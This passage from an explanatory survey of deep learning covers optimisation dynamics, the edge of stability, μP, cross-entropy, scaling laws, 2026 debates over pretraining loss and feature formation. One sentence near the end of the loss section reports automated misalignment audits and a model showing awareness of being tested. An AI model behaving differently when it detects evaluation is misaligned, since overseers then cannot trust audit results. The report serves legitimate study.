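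Another is that many points where the slope is zero are saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others. If we remove the ReLU from the same example, the loss becomes ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and both slopes are zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The loss rises to 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1) and falls to 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1). The only other points where both slopes are zero are those on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is 0, so this surface has no bad minimum.

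A zero-slope point in a large network is a minimum only if the loss surface curves upward in every direction, which seems unlikely with billions of directions. This argument is heuristic because the curvatures in different directions are not independent. Descent leaves a saddle, where some directions curve downward, because any small displacement in one of those directions grows. With curvature λ = −1 and learning rate η = 0.1, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ = 1.1, so a displacement of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in about 49 steps. Mini-batch noise supplies the initial displacement, so saddles slow training more than they stop it.

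Existing proofs cover much simpler networks. Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, can still have surfaces full of saddles, but Simon and colleagues describe special cases in which theorists can solve the whole course of training. For some networks with many more weights than training examples, Lavie and colleagues report proofs that gradient descent reaches a minimum as low, or nearly as low, as any on the surface. Some of the clearest results concern networks in the limit of infinite width. Under one common scaling, each weight barely moves in that limit and training becomes almost as simple as linear regression, but the hidden layers don't learn new features, which is much of what deep networks are for. Training often succeeds even when the conditions of these proofs aren't met, and nobody has proved why. Gradient descent can also get trapped, for example by the permanently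 switched-off ReLUs described earlier.

### The edge of stability

For a whole network, the limit of 2/η applies to the sharpness, S, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) In experiments published in 2021 and recounted by Simon and colleagues, Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures on small images with full-batch gradient descent at various learning rates. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, even though the limit suggests that a successful run must stay below it. This behavior became known as the edge of stability.

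Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a transformer for images with η = 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights then started swinging in the sharpest direction, each swing wider than the last, as the one-weight formula predicts, and the loss went up. On a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing. Here the sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. The loss kept going up and down over short stretches but fell over the run as a whole.

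Damian and colleagues had explained the sudden fall in earlier work, under the name self-stabilisation. Let the weights be displaced by a distance x from the middle of the swing, w̄, in the sharpest direction, u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is ordinary descent. The second produces the swinging, and it averages out because x keeps changing sign. The third contains x², which is positive on both sides of the swing, so it adds a push towards lower sharpness at every step. This push grows quickly as the swings widen, so the instability corrects itself. The usual analysis leaves this effect out because it treats the loss as locally quadratic, with constant curvature.

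Cohen and colleagues turn this into a model of the smoothed path, averaged over the swings, which they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. When one direction is at the edge, σ² must be just large enough to hold the sharpness at 2/η, so we can calculate it without following individual swings. In the image-transformer run, the predicted σ² matched the measured swings, and the smoothed path stayed close to the real one. The ordinary continuous version of gradient descent, which leaves out the second term, drifted away from the real path. The loss also falls steadily along the smoothed path, which shows progress that is hard to see in the jumpy loss of the real run.

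The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. It also does not explain why sharpness tends to rise, which theorists have proved only for deep linear networks. For realistic training, the evidence is still mostly experimental. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite one report of similar behaviour in language models of up to 7 billion weights trained with AdamW, and another that found it common but not universal. When they trained models using a version of Muon without momentum, a measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off. The steps themselves behaved differently from those of gradient descent, which on a quadratic loss with sharpness exactly 2/η reverses the previous step each time and leaves the loss unchanged. With Muon, the loss could stay close to unchanged even when successive steps were far from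 reversing each other.

### A ball in a valley

The common picture of gradient descent as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley works reasonably well while the sharpness is below 2/η, because the steps then stay close to a smooth downhill path. At the edge of stability, gradient descent is more like something bouncing between the valley's walls while it travels along the valley, and Cohen and colleagues use a similar picture. A step can jump across the valley and land higher on the opposite wall, whereas a ball without a push would never end up higher than it started. These jumps also move the weights towards places where the valley is wider.

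Unlike the fixed landscape in the ball analogy, the loss surface changes slightly with each mini-batch, and its lowest points can form long curves rather than a single resting place, as in the two-weight example. Plain gradient descent also lacks the ball's speed and inertia. Momentum adds something similar, but Lavie and colleagues warn that it is not the same as momentum in physics.

### Which solution training finds

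The solutions of the two-weight example all have zero loss, but their sharpness differs. At a solution, where w₁w₂ = 1, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 cannot settle at the second point, because the sharpness there exceeds 10, the limit for that learning rate.

Starting from (4, 0.3), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the nearby solution at about (4, 0.25). With a learning rate of 0.2, the loss climbs from 0.02 to 16.4 in five steps, drops to 0.03 on the sixth, and then goes to zero. The weights end up near (0.75, 1.33), where the sharpness is only 2.3. Only the learning rate differed between the two runs, so it determined which solution each one reached.

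Simon and colleagues report that in larger networks, higher learning rates and smaller batches both push training towards lower curvature. The noise from small batches has a similar effect to the swings, because the square of a random displacement is also positive on average. Whether flatter solutions perform better on new data is a separate question.

The learning rate and batch size both affect the noise, so changing one usually means adjusting the other. A common rule for SGD is to double the learning rate when doubling the batch size. The run then takes half as many steps, each twice as large, and accumulates about the same movement and noise from the same data. With Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. When noise dominates the gradient, a batch four times as large halves √s. Adam divides by √s, so its steps double, and doubling the learning rate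 makes them four times as large, in proportion to the batch.

These rules fail for very large batches. Once the gradient is accurate, averaging more examples barely improves it or reduces the number of steps needed. The batch size where this begins is called the critical batch size. Developers can speed up training by adding processors until they reach it, after which most of the extra computation is wasted. Khona and colleagues found that Muon kept working well at larger batches than AdamW, which is a large part of its appeal for companies with many processors.

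### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but may have the budget to train the largest model only once. Unfortunately, with the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

A hidden unit adds up n products, each a weight times an activation. At the start the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up. If Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about nη times the typical size of an activation. The same learning rate therefore has four times the effect in a network four times as wide.

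Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this separately in each layer. When the width quadruples, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate and initial weight variance by four, divides the final layer's output by four, and leaves the first layer's settings unchanged. This is meant to make each layer's activations change by a similar amount per step at any width, so the best base learning rate should stay roughly the same.

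Apte tested this on language models of widths 128, 256 and 512, and a base learning rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for all three. The learning rate needs a separate correction for the length of the run. Experiments with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps fitted a rule in which the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

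μP has limits in practice. Lavie and colleagues note that the small model has to train on the same dataset as the large one, which is a lot of data for a small model. It must not be too narrow either, and they suggest a width of about 500. The transferred settings also sometimes miss the best ones. The theory itself describes what happens as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain why the settings carry over so well between the finite networks that people actually train.

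## Learning from data by prediction

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss people choose, so what a network learns depends heavily on the source of the correct answers used to compute that loss. Writing those answers by hand is slow and expensive. Language models avoid this in pretraining, the first long phase of their training, by predicting the next token of existing text, where the correct answer is the token that actually follows.

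### Where the right answers come from

Self-supervised learning doesn't need the labels that supervised learning does, because it hides part of the data and trains the network to predict that part from the rest. Next-token prediction hides everything after a given point, while other methods hide words in the middle of a sentence or patches of an image.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations, or supervised fine-tuning, comes after pretraining. People, or sometimes another model, write requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count the loss only on the answer, so that the model learns to reply to requests rather than write them. "Pretraining" and "fine-tuning" refer to stages of training, while "supervised" and "self-supervised" describe where the answers come from. Fine-tuning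 can therefore be done without labels, as when a hospital trains an existing model further on raw medical journals.

Pretraining text is cheap but messy. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes a 6.1-terabyte web scrape that shrank to 750 gigabytes after its makers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and similar clutter. Demonstrations are much scarcer, and laboratories bought many of theirs from companies that paid people to write them. But a model may not need many. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model with 65 billion weights into a capable chatbot using just 1,000 demonstrations. This fits Raschka's view in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

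### Cross-entropy on one sentence

Cross-entropy looks only at the probability p that the model gave to the right next token:

loss = −ln p

The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, 0.25 costs 1.39 and 0.01 costs 4.61. Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With some invented probabilities, it goes like this:

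| Text so far | Right next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss for the sentence is the average, 1.46. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 4.3, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 4.3 tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the cross-entropy loss.

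A transformer makes all these predictions in one forward pass, because attention restricts each prediction to the tokens before it. A batch of 25 million tokens therefore provides about 25 million comparisons for one training step.

Cross-entropy also measures how well a model can compress text. A well-designed code can store an event of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the token with probability 0.25 takes 2 bits and the one with 0.5 takes 1. A model with a lower loss could therefore compress the same text into less space. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the process behind modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

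The average loss on new text cannot reach zero, because people do not always continue the same words in the same way. If two continuations are equally common, a model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. If it gave one 0.9 and the other 0.1, its loss would be 0.11 nats half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

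### How one prediction changes the network

The last layer gives each token i a score, zᵢ, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If c is the right token, the loss is −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its slopes are simple:

right token: ∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1
every other token: ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ

Suppose the only candidates are "chocolate" at 0.25, "coffee" at 0.50 and "rain" at 0.25, and the right token is "chocolate". The slopes are −0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If training could subtract these from the scores directly, the probabilities would become 0.52, 0.30 and 0.19, and the loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.66. "Coffee" loses the most because the model had given it the most probability. In practice, training changes the weights, using slopes that backpropagation computes from these. The weights also affect predictions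 for other sentences, so a real step changes any one prediction much less.

These slopes make cross-entropy better than squared error for correcting confident mistakes. If a single sigmoid output gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, the slope is −0.999 with cross-entropy but only about −0.001 with half the squared error, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

### What good prediction requires

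Nobody tells the model what grammar is or which facts matter. The argument that it learns them anyway is that some tokens are hard to predict without them. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are" more often than "is", although the nearest noun is singular, so predicting the verb requires some knowledge of grammar. Continuing "The capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and continuing "17 × 24 =" requires a procedure for multiplying. A model with these abilities can therefore reach a lower loss than one without them.

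This is not enough, because the model could memorise the answers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text contains, so predicting their sums reliably requires a procedure that works like addition. The network must also be able to represent such a procedure, and gradient descent must be able to find it, which is easiest if partial versions already lower the loss. Trained models' success on new problems suggests that this often happens, but nobody has proved that it must.

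A serious objection is that surface statistics account for much of the improvement. Jurafsky and Martin give figures for models that only count words in *Wall Street Journal* articles. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, giving every word equal probability would produce a loss of 9.9 nats per word. Using word frequencies reduces this to 6.9, and using the previous two words to predict the next reduces it to 4.7. A model can therefore remove more than half of the initial loss by counting short word sequences, without learning any facts or procedures as such.

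Learning a procedure may also lower the average loss very little. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005 nats. A shortcut that usually works can capture much of that small gain. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found signs of such shortcuts in GPT-4, then the leading model. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. A pure letter-shifting procedure would have done equally well on both.

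Training a model to predict rewards it for learning grammar, facts and procedures, but also for learning shortcuts that lower the loss. A low average loss cannot show which of these the model has learned for a given task. Finding out requires testing it on unfamiliar cases or examining the network's internals.

### Scaling laws

Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that when data and compute were not the bottleneck, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights. Doubling N therefore lowered loss by about 5%. Similar power laws held for data and compute, some across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape mattered much less than its size.

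Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined size and data in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, mostly because text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs, so they depend on the dataset, the architecture and the training method.

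Training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of weights active for each token.

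The two studies reached very different conclusions about how to use more compute. According to the 2020 study, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that weights and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times, with roughly 20 tokens per weight. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on most tests with about the same training compute.

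The gap between the two studies came partly from experimental details. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found that the earlier study had left the last layer out of its count of computation, used too long a warmup for small models, and not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the model.

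The 2022 formula needed correcting as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from one of its graphs and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original rounded constants give an optimum of about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens. The new constants give 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to the model DeepMind built.

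The table applies the new formula to both models and to a smaller one with the size and token count of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 2024. The last row is only illustrative, since Llama was trained on different data and is far outside the range of the original experiments.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
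| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Like Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

The small model was trained with more compute than Chinchilla and still has a higher loss, but it takes about a ninth as much computation to produce each token afterwards, and a popular model produces a great many tokens. The 20-to-1 rule leaves out this later computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as they would under the rule, to reduce computation both in use and during reinforcement learning.

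The formula also shows why improving a model through scale alone takes so much compute. Halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens. Doing both takes roughly 49 times the compute and leaves E unchanged.

### Why the curves are power laws

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws in physics, and list predicting scaling laws among the open problems for a theory of deep learning. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) developed one of several partial explanations in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They treat the network as approximating a smooth function on data that vary in d independent ways. If N pieces cover the data, each piece spans a distance of about N^(−1/d). The error of a piecewise-linear approximation grows as the square of that distance, and the loss is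 the square of the error, so the loss scales as N^(−4/d).

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from how often separate skills are needed. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.35), and a network learns the n most common skills, the total frequency of the skills it lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−0.35). Each skill could then appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. This explanation assumes a power law in the frequencies and derives another from it.

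In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) found that a power law can also arise in a way that depends less on the frequencies. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference between features. In a small artificial model with strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for many different feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

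They then examined several families of open language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width m fell as about m^(−0.91). The number of weights N in such families grows roughly as m^2.5, so this corresponds to N^(−0.36), very near the fitted exponent of 0.348 for the size term. The match is encouraging, but the account does not derive the data term, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

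### Training compute in 2026

Scaling laws made it natural to judge a model by its training compute, and several American laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for frontier models. That is enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less compute than this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

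*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. One reply adds that the word "most" allows for the largest models to have used more. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account by 机器之心, relays Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

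Algorithmic progress is consistent with the scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with size and data for one training recipe. Progress changes the recipe, so the same compute produces a better model. Patel and Han tried to separate two sources of progress by training small models with each combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

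Progress in pretraining has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that two years of delayed improvements arrived together. If so, the faster decline may not last.

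### What a lower loss does not tell

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published those losses in November 2026 and proposed that laboratories use them to help set common limits on new models. The first difficulty is comparing the losses, because models can divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25. Both predict the word equally well, but the first has a loss of 0.69 per token and the second has a loss of 1.39. Measuring loss per byte of text fixes this, but the companies also use different test data.

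Even within one company, loss is an incomplete guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures, which set pretraining loss beside Anthropic's own index of performance on many tests:

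| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Of the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 was the best at prediction but only the third most capable. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

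A model with a high loss is not necessarily weak either. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

Researchers also can't tell from the loss which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's curve. Part of the problem is that tests often count an answer as correct only if all of it is right. If each of ten tokens is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the full answer is right only 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it is right 60% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*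 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of scoring. Knowing this helps only if researchers can forecast accuracy on the particular task, which they can't do from the average loss over all text.

A freshly pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. It may also state falsehoods confidently. Vedder blames this on the loss, since a confident guess often matches more of the right answer than hedging does. Cross-entropy penalises overconfident probabilities, but a model with accurate probabilities can still state errors confidently. Suppose the training data narrows a person's birth year to ten equally likely years, and similar texts always state a year. The model minimises its expected loss by giving each year a probability of 0.1 and "I don't know" a probability near zero. When it then samples an answer from those probabilities,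 it will state a wrong year without hedging about nine times out of ten.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change such behaviour without necessarily changing how well the original model predicted text. Some evidence suggests that these methods work better after better pretraining. According to 机器之心, Anthropic gave four models similar later training, and those with stronger pretraining scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

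## How features form inside the network

The loss measures how good a network's predictions are, but not how the network arrives at them. The intermediate steps happen in the hidden layers. Training sets the weights there too, but nobody specifies what the layers should compute.

### Representations, features and circuits

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes an input. In the exclusive-or network, it is the pair (h₁, h₂). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that gives each input a list of numbers. A deeper network has a different representation of the same input at every layer.

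A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, a two-number representation might encode "this text is in French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activations (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent even though both activations are large.

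A feature is different from a neuron, which is another name for a unit. In the example, neither unit alone shows whether the text is French. Some features correspond to a single unit, but others are spread over many, and one unit can contribute to several features. Features also need not match human concepts. A network may encode a property that people have no word for, or divide a familiar subject in an unfamiliar way.

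A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. The three units of the exclusive-or network form a very small circuit. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person must reverse engineer to read. These definitions are provisional, and Simon and colleagues list a precise mathematical definition of features among the field's open problems.

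### How a layer acquires useful features

Backpropagation gives each hidden unit a slope that depends on how the next layer uses the unit. Suppose a hidden unit has a positive weight to the "cat" output of an image classifier. When the network gives a cat photograph too low a cat score, gradient descent changes the hidden unit's incoming weights so that the unit responds more strongly to that photograph. When a dog photograph gets too high a cat score, gradient descent makes the unit respond less to it. Over many images, the unit comes to respond to whatever separates the cats from the dogs.

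The weight from the unit to the output also changes, growing if the unit tends to be active on cats. A slight accidental correlation in the random starting weights can grow because a change in either layer makes a change in the other more useful. The same thing happens between hidden layers in a deeper network, and each layer comes to simplify the task of the layers above it.

Simon and colleagues report that in trained classifiers, examples of different classes move further apart with each layer, often at a regular rate. By the last hidden layer, the examples of each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages are equally far apart. One study of language models found that each layer reduced a measure of next-token prediction error by roughly the same factor.

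### A network simple enough to solve

Theorists can calculate the whole process for one kind of network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions, y = W₂W₁x. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently because its output depends on products of weights.

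Suppose the network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with its own input unit. All four grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits the table of these facts into components. Each component pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for.

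| Component | Strength s |
|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 1 |

The exact solution needs four assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, as they do here. The learning rate must be small enough to treat training as continuous. The starting weights must line up with the components, so that the components do not interfere with each other. Each component must start out equally strong in both layers.

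For one component, let a be the strength of the connection from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network has learned the component when the product ab equals s, so this component's part of the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts training steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Now let u = ab, the amount of the component that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Since a = b, the sum a² + b² is 2u, and so

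τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow when u is near zero, because the slope for each layer contains the other layer's tiny weight. It speeds up as u grows and slows down again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

which is an S-shaped curve. With a learning rate of 0.001, u₀ = 0.000001 and s = 1, the network needs about 5,800 steps to learn the first tenth of the component, but only 2,200 more to reach nine tenths. Anyone watching the loss would see a long plateau and then a sudden drop. The plateau is the saddle point from the earlier example ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is this same loss with s = 1.

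The time needed to learn half of a component is (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1), which is inversely proportional to s apart from the logarithm. A component with s = 4 is half learned after 1,900 steps and one with s = 1 after 6,900, so the stronger one is learned 3.6 times as fast. This ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. A single layer of weights, which follows τ dw/dt = s − w, does not learn stronger components first, because it learns half of every component in the same 693 steps.

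The network in the example therefore first learns what living things have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally what distinguishes a canary from a salmon. Saxe and colleagues note that earlier work had found that infants' concepts develop in a similar progression. If the hidden layer has only two units, the network learns only the two strongest components and never learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon.

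### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with an S-shaped activation function on 32 items, whose 1,000 properties came from a larger version of the branching tree above. The network's components rose along similar curves, but the researchers warn that this probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. They also report that greater depth and smaller starting weights each strengthen this tendency in linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to ReLU networks by building on linear modules.

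The linear theory leaves out features that combine inputs nonlinearly. In exclusive-or, neither input alone correlates with the answer, so a linear network can learn only the average answer. A ReLU network can solve the problem, but its learning curve does not follow from the simple equation.

### Lazy and rich training

A nonlinear network can also learn a task without forming new features. Suppose the output is y = α(w₁w₂ − 1), where α is a fixed multiplier, both weights start at 1, and the target output is 1. The output starts at 0, much as it starts near 0 in a wide network because the outputs of many random units roughly cancel. If α is 30, w₁w₂ only has to reach about 1.033, so each weight grows from 1 to about 1.017. If α is 0.1, w₁w₂ has to reach 11, so each weight grows to about 3.3.

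Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second kind rich. Simon and colleagues show the difference by repeating a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others. They trained a "student" network with 200 ReLU units to match the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with three, using inputs of two numbers. They multiplied the student's output by 0.1 in one run and by 30 in another. At 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three units. At 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

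In the lazy case, a function called the neural tangent kernel describes training almost completely. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. If the network's output for x′ is too high by e, a step with learning rate η changes the output for x by about −ηeK(x, x′). With a large K between two photographs, a correction on one carries over to the other.

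K normally changes during training because the slopes depend on the weights. In the two-weight example, K is α²(w₁² + w₂²), which grows by only 3% when α is 30 but elevenfold when α is 0.1. If K stays nearly constant, training amounts to linear regression on fixed features, which the architecture and the random initial weights determine. Theorists can then predict how well the network will do on new data. These predictions are often too pessimistic for real networks, which can learn features that suit the task and so need fewer examples.

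The infinite-width limits described earlier can produce either kind of training. Shrinking the final layer's weights in proportion to 1/√width gives the lazy limit, and shrinking them in proportion to 1/width gives the rich one. Maximal update parametrisation is designed to stay in the rich regime. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to lazy during fine-tuning, which would make sense if fine-tuning mostly reuses features built in pretraining.

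### Word vectors and board positions

Some of the first well-known evidence that networks learn features as directions came from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained shallow networks to predict words from their neighbours, which gave each word a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". The team tested this arithmetic on 19,544 analogies, including some that matched countries with their capitals and verbs with their past tenses. Their best network of this type, with 1,000 numbers per word, got about 66% exactly right.

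The network was trained only to predict which words occur near each other, without any labels for gender or capitals. Consistent differences in the words that occurred nearby became consistent directions. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the test excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest vector is often one of those three, such as "king".

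A study of the board game Othello gives stronger evidence, because the researchers also changed the representation and observed the effect. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. The team trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when the transformer had random weights.

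A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the board state, Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe would read one disc as having changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They contained about 0.1 errors on average when checked against the legal moves on that board, compared with 2.7 when the activations were left unaltered.

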